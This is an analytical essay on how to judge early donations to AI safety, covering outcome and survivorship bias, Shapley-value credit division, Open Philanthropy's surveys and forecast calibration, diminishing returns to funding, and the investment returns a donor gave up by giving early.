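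Many histories of the early gifts rely on memory. The complaint that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition should have funded more deep learning is more than hindsight, because Open Philanthropy made it in 2015. There is no similar record from the time for Thiel's early gifts, and a donor who now says he could see in 2005 where AI was heading may sincerely believe it even if he could not.

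Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions, such as whether to perform a risky operation, or about gambles. The students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known, as well as the result. When the result was good, they thought the reasoning was better and the decision maker more competent, or they were more willing to let that person decide for them. Students who were asked about it said that results should not affect their judgments, even though they did.

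The first of these studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people online and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Similarly, the tone of the forum arguments about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI changed within days of Altman's dismissal in 2023, although nobody had learned anything new about how the funder had decided in 2017.

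Taking results into account can be reasonable. The students had all the decision maker's information, while people who judge Thiel or McCaleb have almost none of it, so they can learn something from the result. Suppose careful donors succeed with one gift in ten and careless donors with one in twenty, and half of all donors are careful. A single success then raises the chance that a donor was careful from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, while a single failure lowers it only to 49 per cent. Successes therefore deserve some weight, but a good deal less than most verdicts give them, and failures deserve almost none.

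### The gifts nobody remembers

Survivorship bias makes a whole group of gifts look as good as its best-known members. James Martin's money paid for a school of several research institutes at Oxford, but people who praise him as an early donor to AI safety are thinking only of FHI. If his school had backed ten institutes with £1.3 million each and only FHI had mattered, that success would have cost £13 million. A donor copying Martin would have to fund all ten, because Martin could not have known in 2005 which one would matter.

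Some small projects on the future of AI must also have received money in the 2000s and left no trace, since no one writes a forum history of a group that closed after two years. The people who write these histories also tend to have stayed in the field. A student who read Yudkowsky in 2008, found him off-putting and went to work on something else is unlikely to appear in them, although losing him should count against the value of the early gifts.

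### Grantors and grantees as judges

The people who made a grant usually know the most about it, but they also have the most to lose from an unfavourable verdict, and they decide what to publish. Before publication, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley each read Open Philanthropy's account of the grant they had received. Such review catches factual errors, but a funder that expects to work with a grantee again has a strong reason to soften its criticism. Coefficient Giving also took its figure for the careers of MATS alumni from MATS itself.

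Asking the grantees has its own difficulties. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) sent an anonymous survey to 58 people from the university groups it had helped. According to the 28 replies it received in January 2022, 35 per cent of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise, and 54 per cent would have gone ahead more slowly or taken more of the researchers' time. Anonymity made it easier to be honest, but the respondents wanted the help to continue, which may have led them to overstate its value. People who had hardly noticed the help may not have replied. Respondents also had to guess what they would have done without it.

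Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success. MIRI had no obvious reason to exaggerate when it told its supporters in 2020 that its newer research had largely failed. Open Philanthropy likewise gained little by writing that some winners of the 2015 competition would probably have done the same work anyway. Even these admissions are not perfectly neutral, since an organisation about to change direction may find it convenient to describe the old one as hopeless.

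### The final result is still unknown

Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so every verdict depends on a guess about how the danger works. For example, training language models with human feedback makes them more likely to do what people want, and it also made them much easier to sell. Money that supported the method's inventors looks well spent if the main danger is a machine that ignores people's wishes, but it may have done harm if the main danger is a commercial race.

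When a gift could have had large effects in either direction, a small change of opinion can reverse the verdict. Suppose someone sees a 55 per cent chance that a gift lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a 45 per cent chance that it raised the risk by the same amount. On balance, they would judge that it lowered the risk by one in ten million. If bad news about the AI industry leads them to move ten percentage points from the first possibility to the second, the gift will seem exactly as harmful as it had seemed good. Verdicts on gifts to OpenAI and on the conferences where DeepMind's founders met investors are very sensitive to such changes. Verdicts on doctoral stipends are less so, though a student may go on to work for a company that some people think is making things worse.

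### Dividing the credit

People who agree about what happened can still disagree about who should get the credit. Suppose a project worth 100 needs a first funder to start it and a later funder to finish it, and produces nothing if either is missing. Each funder's counterfactual impact is then 100, so if both report it, they claim a total of 200.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the orders in which the contributors could have joined. If the earlier funder joins first, he adds nothing alone, and the later funder then adds 100. In the reverse order, the earlier funder adds the 100. Each therefore averages 50. The first Stanford grant in the chain that led to MATS was probably in the earlier funder's position, since it would have achieved little without the later money.

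Now suppose that either of two first funders, A and B, could have started the project alone, and that the later funder, C, is still essential. If A had stayed away, B would have started the project, so A's counterfactual impact is zero, and so is B's. C's is 100. The three funders can join in six orders, and C completes the project in the four where A or B joins before him. When C comes first, whichever of A and B comes second completes it, so A and B each complete it in one order out of six.

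| Situation | Contributor | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both funders are essential | First funder | 100 | 50 |
| | Later funder | 100 | 50 |
| Either first funder is enough | First funder A | 0 | 16.7 |
| | First funder B | 0 | 16.7 |
| | Later funder C | 100 | 66.7 |

The second situation resembles DeepMind's early funding, if Thiel or Tallinn alone could have got the company going. Each could then say that his own investment made no difference. This is awkward for someone who thinks DeepMind made the world more dangerous, because neither investor would be to blame. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, discusses a similar case in which ten people each release a copy of a harmful program. One copy is enough to do all the damage, so none of the ten made things worse by the counterfactual measure, but Shapley values give each of them a tenth of the blame.

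Sempere describes himself as enthusiastic about Shapley values, almost to the point of partisanship. He likes them because they add up to the total impact, give equal contributors equal credit and do not depend on who arrived first. Counterfactual impacts often do not add up to the total, and he argues that they can also lead people to choose badly. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that needs both gifts and produces 15 units of good, or separate projects that produce 10 each, for a total of 20. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so donors who want the largest counterfactual impact will choose the joint project and do less good. The joint project's Shapley value is only 7.5 for each donor, so donors who want the largest Shapley value will choose the separate projects.

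A later forum post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls Shapley values "indisputably correct" for cases in which people cooperate. Critics disagree, at least when the values are used to decide where to give. If Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and cannot take the money back, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. She should join him, but the simple Shapley calculation still gives her a higher value for going elsewhere.

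The critics' other example is closer to the choices donors face. Suppose a donor has $5,000. One project would save three lives, but another donor is almost certain to pay for it, and it cannot use more money. A second project would save one life and has no other donor. Giving to the second project would save one more person, while the three people helped by the first will almost certainly live whatever the donor does. Yet the simple Shapley calculation favors the first project, because it credits the donor with half of the three lives, or 1.5, compared with one life for the second.

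Defenders of Shapley values can treat the other donor's decision as fixed and leave him out of the calculation. That gives the right answer, but with only one contributor left, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. The two measures also agree if donors who plan together treat themselves as a single donor. For a choice that is still open, it seems best to ask what each option would change. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit among people who have already acted.

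Even there, the answer depends on how one counts the contributors. If two separate later funders were both essential, the first funder's share would fall from 50 to 33, although his gift was the same. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders in an Indian state, and 500,000 more people get vaccinated. If the government counts as one body, the charity gets credit for half of these vaccinations, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten essential agencies, the charity's share falls to one eleventh, and the cost rises to $2.20 each. Anyone who tried this calculation for *Superintelligence* would have to decide whether Martin, his school's later donors, Oxford University and Savulescu, who told Bostrom about Martin's plans, each count as a contributor.

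The method also requires guessing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. With ten contributors there are 1,024 combinations, and only one of them happened. Even a single guess, such as what Bostrom would have written without FHI, is hard to make. Shapley values share credit fairly once people agree on these guesses, but they do not help anyone make them.

### What people in the field say influenced them

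Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy tried a more direct approach, surveying people who did, or hoped to do, work it considered important for the long-term future, including on AI risk. Eli Rose ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel. Of the 242 people they invited, 217 replied, and each received $200 for what was probably about three hours' work.

Open Philanthropy and its advisers picked respondents who seemed likely to do a great deal of good, and whose promise had mostly become clear since mid-2017, so the sample was not random. Some advisers worked for organisations that the questionnaire asked about, and the leaders of MIRI and FHI were among those who commented on its design. Advisers also gave each respondent a secret score for the likely value of their career, so that some answers could count for more than others. Rose warned that these scores were very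 rough.

In the first questions, which did not mention any organisation, respondents listed what had helped them to do more good than their peers, starting from their teenage years, and then chose the four most important things. Their 867 answers included supportive families and an open-minded nature. Later they rated 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot to have positive impact", and picked the three that had helped most.

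FHI and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky did well on every measure of influence Rose used. So did the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Peter Singer's works. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) formed a second group, which scored highly on some measures and less well on others. MIRI was in neither group. When people named a training programme that MIRI and CFAR had run together, Open Philanthropy gave each half the credit, on the advice of Anna Salamon, who had ties to both.

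The results reflect better on MIRI's early donors than its absence suggests. Their money supported Yudkowsky while he wrote the Sequences, and it also helped start LessWrong, but the questionnaire listed his writing, LessWrong and MIRI separately. Judging the gifts would mean adding together parts of these scores. FHI's donors could similarly claim some credit for Bostrom's books. The rankings also ignore cost, and counting it would further favour the early gifts, because both institutes spent very little in the 2000s.

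These rankings rest on small numbers. FHI came fifth on one measure even though fewer than 16 people put it among their four most important influences. The survey also included few people whom MIRI or FHI had influenced before 2015 (Rose thought most of the effects it recorded came between 2015 and 2018), so it may underestimate the oldest gifts.

Before the survey, Rose thought a few projects might prove more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. In the ratings, the best project scored only about forty times as many points as the worst. This is weak evidence against the idea behind hits-based giving, because a respondent could give an influence at most ten times as many points as one that had helped slightly. People also cannot easily tell whether a book changed their career a little or completely.

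Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second among the 34 when respondents saw its name in a list, but only thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences themselves. They knew that their largest potential funder would see their replies with their names attached. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore this ranking. He also checked 50 questionnaires closely and found that about a fifth of the respondents contradicted themselves by leaving an organisation, book or group out of their four main influences and later ranking it above one they had included.

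The most serious limit is that nearly all the respondents had gone on to do good work. A book may have persuaded five of them and put off fifty other people who would have done equally well. Rose did find more negative reactions to organisations and writings from the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's blogs, than to others. But the respondents did not include people whom those organisations and writings had driven away completely.

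Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023. Asya Bergal, who funds training and recruitment there, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Of 329 respondents, 11 per cent put Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences, 4 per cent Bostrom's and 3 per cent FHI. University groups led with 25 per cent. MIRI is not on the published list, which includes influences that only five people named. The decline is to be expected as newer people enter the field through newer programmes, and it should not count against the older gifts. Bergal also reports that 60 per cent of respondents named something her team was funding. She used the figure to encourage readers to take up this kind of work, but it shares a weakness with the earlier results, the lack of a comparison with people who went through those programmes and left.

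### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began recording numerical predictions about their grants in early 2016. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) compared the outcomes of the 743 that staff had marked true or false with the original forecasts. No such predictions exist for the gifts of Thiel, Martin or McCaleb.

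The staff were quite well calibrated: things they called 30 per cent likely happened roughly 30 per cent of the time. The clearest exception was predictions they rated above 90 per cent, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these, so the result could be partly bad luck. Staff who want a grant approved also have a reason to sound sure of it.

Open Philanthropy's staff were less good at telling which events would happen. Prieto measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. The staff averaged 0.217. Prieto thought they might do better if they spent longer on each forecast,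 since they made most of them in seconds or minutes.

These figures cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare, and Prieto does not give a separate result for AI. The person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true. Another 602 predictions had come due, but nobody had marked them true or false. Staff often marked predictions when they considered renewing a grant, so the 743 marked predictions may include too many from grants that went well.

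Most of Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants concern milestones within a few years, such as hiring staff. One of Prieto's examples was an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, which is partly a prediction of its own behaviour. When it funded CHAI in 2016, it predicted the centre's spending and reputation, and both predictions could have come true without the grant making AI any safer. The record is a reason to trust Open Philanthropy's staff about what a grantee will do in the next two years, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can judge which grants will matter most.

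### How quickly a donor can change his mind

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was unusually quick to change his mind about some of his gifts. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025), written later in the same year as the gifts, lists about $460,000 in donations, including $100,000 from a fund that let him choose the recipients. He had given $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs short events where people try out AI safety research, but would now give perhaps $50,000. He had also paid about $25,000 for a public debate in London on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and would not pay for it again.

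He didn't claim that either project had gone badly. At first he had tried to give the way he thought the AI safety community should. He then decided he was more likely to find something exceptional by backing researchers whose ideas he personally admired. He had also lost faith in public outreach. He explained in the comments that he had come to think great success depended more on skill than on luck, so he no longer wanted to recruit large numbers of people and hope for the best.

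Ngo's opinion of the two projects fell within months because his theory of what matters had changed, and it could change back. Verdicts on older gifts can change for the same reason. When someone now praises the early money for MIRI's blogs and regrets the money for its mathematics, that judgment rests partly on results and partly on current opinion about whether mathematics or public persuasion is more likely to help.

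### How to judge the next gifts better

Donors could write down forecasts before they give, as Open Philanthropy's staff already do, and include what they expect to happen if they don't give. A record of only how likely a project was to succeed lets later judges see whether the result surprised the donor, but not whether the donor expected the money to make a difference. The forecasts should also cover harm. If Open Philanthropy had published an estimate in 2017 of how much its grant would speed up OpenAI, critics would at least know whether it had considered the possibility and thought it small.

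Rejected applicants would provide evidence about what happens without a grant, as they could for MATS. For the 2015 competition, someone could compare the eight or so extra projects that Open Philanthropy's money made possible with the next eight on the list. Sixteen projects are too few for a firm conclusion, since four successes against two could easily be chance, but several competitions together might be enough. A funder could also draw lots among applicants it finds equally good, so that nobody could attribute the winners' later success to their having been better from the start.

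People sometimes build good careers after being rejected. FHI once turned down Ryan Kidd, who then joined the first MATS programme and now leads MATS. An evaluator who looked only at people FHI had accepted would miss him, and might give FHI too much credit for careers that would have gone well without it.

This method is little help with the largest early gifts, because Martin did not reject a similar institute that could be compared with FHI. A better assessment of those gifts would need reviewers who can read private documents, can publish whatever they find, and do not depend on the funder or the grantee for their next job. That independence is difficult in such a small field. Complete outsiders, however, may not know the subject well enough. MIRI complained that the academics who reviewed its papers had little time to learn it. A group of insiders and outsiders, with enough time and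 money from a third party, would probably do better than either alone.

Sempere was surprised, when he reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done so. A thorough review of a $30,000 grant might cost too much to be worthwhile, but a $300,000 inquiry into Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI would have cost only 1 per cent of the grant.

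## Were the early opportunities unusually good?

Donors could not learn from even a thorough study of one grant whether a dollar given to AI safety in 2005 or 2015 did more good than a dollar given today. If the early donations did more good per dollar, their successes are a poor guide to what money can do in AI safety now, and donors might do better looking for another field as small as AI safety was then.

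### The case for early money

Alexander Berger argued in a late 2025 Stanford Social Innovation Review essay that "the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far". His two examples of a surprisingly large return are AI safety and the American movement to legalise more housing. In the housing movement, a grant allowed Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee who had been campaigning in his spare time, to campaign full-time. Hanlon later founded a group that helped pass a California law that could lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes.

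Berger also wrote that some of his organisation's largest regrets are about not investing in neglected areas sooner. He gave lead poisoning as an example, but did not say that the organisation should have funded AI safety earlier. Its work on biosecurity suggests that early funding can train experts without getting governments to follow their advice. The organisation helped build the field before Covid-19, but Berger thinks the world handled the pandemic badly and has since made few of the necessary reforms.

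Berger's March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving has a section headed "Early bets compound". He had spent most of his career there on global health and was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, so he is not defending a view he has always held. However, he wrote both pieces partly to attract donors or staff.

The 2018 forum history suggests how the value of early grants might compound. It argued that the AI safety community would have to become much larger to have any real effect on AI. Early grants would hardly matter unless that happened, and then they would matter mostly by influencing who joined the community, which of its thinkers had a big enough reputation to reach the public, what culture newcomers absorbed, and which organisations were ready when bigger funders arrived. The history therefore advised donors to treat a grant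 partly as a hiring decision and ask whom it would bring into the field.

GiveWell is the history's example of donations that led to much larger ones. It never focused on AI, but it attracted Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and their partnership with GiveWell became Open Philanthropy. The author concluded that GiveWell's early supporters deserve some credit for the larger donations. They probably do, although none of them could have planned it. Moskovitz and Tuna would presumably have given away much of their fortune anyway, so GiveWell's backers influenced where the couple's money went more than how much they gave.

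### Logarithmic returns

The usual argument that early dollars do more good is that people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. Cotton-Barratt, the Oxford mathematician who gave to MIRI in 2016, proposed a simple formula for this, which he calls the law of logarithmic returns. If a field has received F dollars, the value of its work is k ln(F) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and k depends on the field. The next dollar is then worth k/F. A dollar added to $1 million therefore does 100 times as much good as a dollar added to $100 million.

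AI safety has grown by roughly that much. AI Impacts estimated the field's 2014 spending at $1.75 million, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave $157 million for technical safety research, about 90 times as much. These are yearly amounts, while the formula uses running totals, so they show only the rough scale of the growth.

In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt derives the formula from a few assumptions. A field has many separate problems, their difficulty varies enormously, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Suppose ten problems cost $10,000 each to solve, another ten cost $100,000 each and another ten cost $1 million each. Solving the first group costs $100,000, the second $1 million and the third $10 million. Each group does the same amount of good but costs ten times as much as the one before. He found that the result is roughly the same whether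 researchers choose the best problems first or work on all of them at once.

The formula fits some real cases, such as drug research, where US regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while resources have grown exponentially. It does not fit a field in which one discovery matters far more than all the others, which is how many people see *Superintelligence*. Cotton-Barratt also warned that it does not hold at the beginning of a field. He cited research by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones.

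AI safety was a new field in 2010. If its returns grew with the square root of F, the value of the next dollar would be proportional to 1/√F, and the early dollar's advantage would fall from 100 times to 10. Cotton-Barratt doubted that the number of eminent contributors was a good measure of progress, so this is only a rough correction.

In other kinds of work, early dollars have no advantage. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to remove a pile of rubbish, where the last load costs about as much as the first. A post from the Global Priorities Project describes a task with a long, predictable part that someone has to finish before anything works, so the first dollars achieve nothing unless others follow.

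### What if later donors would have done the same work?

A more basic problem is that the formula compares each dollar with past spending, but an early donor's counterfactual impact also depends on later spending. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumed that the chance of solving a safety problem in time depends on the total that people put into it before they need the solution.

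Suppose donors would give $100 million to a problem in total, but the first donor keeps his $1 million. The next researchers will start with the easy work he would have funded, so by the deadline the field will be missing its last and hardest $1 million of work. The same work would be missing if the last donor had stayed away, so in this case the first dollar is worth no more than the last. A forum commenter similarly argued that whoever picks the low-hanging fruit leaves less of it for everyone else, so the effects should cancel out.

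In his second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so a field made 1 per cent larger today will always be 1 per cent larger than it would have been. A gift of $10,000 to a field with $1 million adds 1 per cent. By the time the field reaches $100 million, that gift has added $1 million. The same $10,000 given then would add only a hundredth of 1 per cent. The early dollar is again 100 times as valuable, but only because it made the field grow.

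Cotton-Barratt thought both models were extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. The 2018 history implies that the second is closer to the truth, because most of what it credits to the early gifts came through people and money that arrived later. The commenter disagreed, since interest in AI safety might grow mainly because AI improves, regardless of earlier safety work.

The cases partly support both of them. *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference helped persuade Karnofsky, who then directed hundreds of millions of dollars to the field. But he also cited progress in deep learning, and ChatGPT probably brought in more people than any early gift. If making the early field 1 per cent larger made the later field only 0.1 per cent larger, an early dollar would be worth about ten times as much as a late one.

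In 2015, Cotton-Barratt mainly wanted to compare work that would help if advanced AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the following 50. Colleagues at FHI thought the early arrival was much less likely, with a median estimate of 0.22 for its odds relative to the later one. But they also expected people to do about ten times as much relevant work before a late arrival. Under the first model, this made extra work on the early scenario about three times as valuable, while under the second, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable. A donor in 2015 therefore had a respectable reason to fund research for an early arrival even while thinking it unlikely, although Cotton-Barratt suspected that many people would avoid such work for fear of looking silly afterwards.

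Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why the value of early work depends on the kind of work. People cannot see far ahead, so research done decades before a danger arrives may address the wrong problem. But some research takes many steps that must be done in order, and a field is easier to redirect while it is small. MIRI's history fits this argument quite well. Its early mathematics turned out to have little to do with the systems companies now build, but the people it drew in could change subject as the technology changed.

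### Was money the constraint?

Small fields vary in how much money they can use. The 2018 history describes funding as a major bottleneck for AI safety organisations between 2000 and 2010, but Berger's letter says that talent and strategic clarity were both in short supply when his organisation began funding the field around 2015.

Both are probably right about their own period. In 2005 Bostrom and Yudkowsky already wanted to do the work, but few donors would pay for it. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but few people to give it to. Cotton-Barratt thought safety research in mainstream machine learning needed people more than money. If only one early dollar in ten could pay for useful work, a hundredfold advantage would shrink to tenfold.

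By early 2025, according to Berger, technical safety research no longer lacked promising approaches and was limited mainly by funding and talent. His staff invited proposals and approved grants faster, and the organisation's giving to the field rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. An extra dollar may therefore have been easier to use well in 2025 than in 2016. The 2018 history predicted that large funding gaps at established organisations would stay closed. This was reasonable at the time, but MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised only a little over half of its target.

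Donors could also help end the shortage of people. Most of Open Philanthropy's early money in the field went to research centres and training, and some of the researchers Coefficient Giving can fund today came through them. This is a reason to rate early gifts that trained people above those that paid for results.

The table applies these corrections one at a time. It compares a dollar added when the field has $1 million with a dollar added when it has $100 million.

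| Assumption | Value of the early dollar relative to the late one |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns to money already spent | 100 times |
| Square-root returns | 10 times |
| Logarithmic returns, but only a tenth of early money is usable | 10 times |
| Later donors would do the same work, and early work attracts nobody | The same |
| Early work attracts later work in full proportion | 100 times |
| Early work attracts a tenth as much | About 10 times |

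The corrections can also combine. If only a tenth of early money was usable and it attracted only a tenth as much later work, an early dollar would have no clear advantage over a later one.

### What the same money could have earned

A donor in 2010 could instead have invested the money and given it away later. The early gift was the better choice only if it did more good than the larger sum would do today.

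A dollar invested at the start of 2010 in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would now be worth about $8.90, with dividends reinvested through 2025. NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills* shows an investment in the index growing from $142,345 at the end of 2009 to $382,850 at the end of 2018, or 2.69 times its starting value. A return of about 31 per cent in 2019, followed by the returns for 2020 to 2025 in US500's *S&P 500 Returns By Year*, brings the dollar to about $8.20. S&P Global gives the same returns for 2024 and 2025. The index had risen another 8.1 per cent by early December 2026, without dividends, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

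An early gift therefore had to do about nine times as much good per dollar as a gift today. The same calculation gives these figures for other years.

| Invested at the start of | What happened that year | Value of $1 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | MIRI's founding | $8.10 |
| 2005 | James Martin's gift to Oxford | $9.10 |
| 2010 | DeepMind's founding | $8.90 |
| 2012 | Karnofsky's advice to save instead of funding MIRI | $7.60 |
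| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's competition | $4.40 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $3.80 |

The hurdle is roughly the same for the oldest gifts as for those of 2010, because two market crashes left the index at the end of 2009 close to its level in 2000 and 2005. It is much lower for the later gifts.

If an early dollar was worth 100 times a late one, giving it early was far better than investing it and giving the resulting $8.90 later. If it was worth ten times as much, the two options come out almost equal, and with no growth effect the donor should have waited. MIRI was spending about $500,000 a year in early 2011. That sum, invested at the start of 2010, would now be about $4.4 million, more than MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had raised before Moskovitz's gift. Even at $100,000 for each additional safety researcher, several times the cost that Arb Research's figures imply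 for AI Safety Camp, it could pay for 44 researchers.

A year of the early institute quite possibly did more than that, since it was paying Yudkowsky while he built up LessWrong's readership. The summer fellowships may have led to about four full-time careers, which would not be enough on their own.

It is also a little unfair to judge the donors of 2010 against $8.90, because they could not have known how well shares would do. The index returned about 9.3 per cent a year from 1928 to 2009, on NYU Stern's figures, and at that rate $1 would have grown to about $4.50 by now. Some of the difference comes from investors' enthusiasm for AI. A donor who foresaw how powerful AI would become could have done much better than the index by buying shares in the companies that stood to gain, so anyone who claims that foresight should be judged against a figure higher than $8.90.

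In *Give Later*, the economist Eva Vivalt favours a fund that invests donations and spends them strategically in the future, partly because people discount the future too much. But she advises donors to put money into such a fund now, since they might otherwise change their minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* weighs investment returns against the diminishing value of spending in its models, and argues in its subtitle that the field should probably be spending more now. Waiting is also riskier for AI safety than for most causes, because the money saved may be useless if the decisive years pass before anyone spends it.

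### Early for the field or early for the organisation

People who praise early gifts often conflate two meanings of "early". A gift can be early for the field, made when few people worked on AI safety, or early for the organisation, made when the recipient was new. Martin's money for FHI was early in both senses, while Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was early in neither. If the advantage of early gifts comes mostly from helping new organisations, similar opportunities should still exist.

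Manifund, a non-profit funding platform, is designed to find such opportunities. It gives AI safety experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each to spend on projects they choose. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes three of the grants he thinks were most successful. He works for Manifund and wrote partly to raise money for the programme, but he calls his opinions "low-confidence hot takes".

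In late 2023, four of the experts gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and the colleagues he then founded Timaeus with. The group wanted to test whether sudden changes during a neural network's training could explain the structures that form inside it. One of the four experts, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than an ordinary donor could. Timaeus has since published many papers and received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

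Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money, but that Manifund got it started several months sooner. Hoogland says the public support also helped win over later funders. Months matter when AI is advancing quickly, but Martin's gift may have decided whether FHI existed at all. New organisations in a well-funded field can usually try another funder, but the first ones often couldn't, so a gift that came early for both the organisation and the field could change more.

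ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, got $37,000 from Manifund's experts in 2023 and 2024. It was already well known but ran on $35,000 a year with two part-time staff. According to one of the experts, philanthropists avoided funding work on China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. The newsletter has since grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000, and ChinaTalk reported on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most of the Western press. A large field can evidently still contain neglected subjects, so a gift's date is only a rough guide to how much others were giving to similar work.

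The third grant was $9,000 towards an annual survey of AI safety research. Other donors added $12,000 and Open Philanthropy $5,000. The new edition got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous one, and Neel Nanda, one of the two experts who had paid for it, is less sure than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant. Richardson would still make it again. All three examples come from a funder's list of favourites, so they show that good small gifts were still available after 2019, but not how common they were.

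Today's donations may also be early compared with those still to come. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, the blogger jefftk wishes he had given more to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. He expects Anthropic's staff to give large sums once they can sell their shares, and thinks his own money will go much further before then. In his example, $100,000 would increase funding by 9 per cent in one year but by only 1 per cent in the next. He admits that Anthropic could fail or that its staff might prefer other causes.

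### Famous successes and the typical early dollar

Coefficient Giving normally tries to divide its budget so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its programmes. A grant is inframarginal if it is better than the last one the funder can afford. Berger writes in his letter that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were "deeply inframarginal". In these cases, staff first had to recruit a founder or practically create an organisation, and the resulting grant was far better than it needed to be to get funded.

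A hypothetical funder in 2010 makes ten grants of $100,000. One does 1,000 units of good, and the other nine do 10 units each. The average is 109 units, but an eleventh grant would probably do about 10, or fewer if the funder had ranked its options well. People who later hear only about the best grant will think that $100,000 could do 1,000 units of good in 2010, a hundred times what another donor could have expected. MATS is the kind of success they would hear about, but an extra $250,000 for student projects in 2019 would not have produced a second MATS.

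In Berger's examples, finding the founder was also harder than providing the money. He says that creating new grantees takes far more of his staff's time per dollar at the beginning. A donor who had money but no time to search could not have made such grants in any year. Some of the credit that people give to early donations therefore belongs to the people who worked out where the money should go.

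This objection is weaker for the oldest gifts. Before 2015 the field consisted almost entirely of MIRI and FHI, so extra money for AI safety would very likely have gone to an organisation that later became famous. But it would have funded one more researcher or conference there, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky already had salaries and more money could not have hired another researcher of Bostrom's calibre.

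### Choosing whose ideas spread

The formula treats all early dollars alike, but the first donors to a field also help decide what people in it believe. A participant in a forum discussion on early giving pointed out that groups with very different opinions compete for money and influence under the name of AI safety. They differ on whether to concentrate on superintelligence or a wide range of benefits and harms, whether to seek major regulation or small improvements, and whether to campaign loudly or work quietly with officials. Early donors can choose which of these groups reach a larger audience.

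The participant saw this as one of the most important reasons to donate early. According to the 2018 history, such a choice might last because new staff absorb the culture of the people who hired them and then carry it into organisations of their own. An early donor can therefore do unusual good or unusual harm, depending on their judgment. Thiel, Tallinn and Martin supported people who feared a single superhuman machine that would escape human control. If that fear is right, the donors' influence was a large benefit on top of the research they paid for, but if critics such as Carla Cremer are right, it led a generation of researchers to neglect other dangers.

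Early choices are not permanent, however. Only a minority of technical researchers are now interested in MIRI's theories, and people who had moved on to other approaches developed the training method that AI companies adopted. In his letter, Berger encourages his staff to take responsibility for whole problems but warns them not to treat grantees as subcontractors who carry out the funder's vision. That danger is greatest when a field has only one or two donors, as AI safety often did in the years that people now praise.
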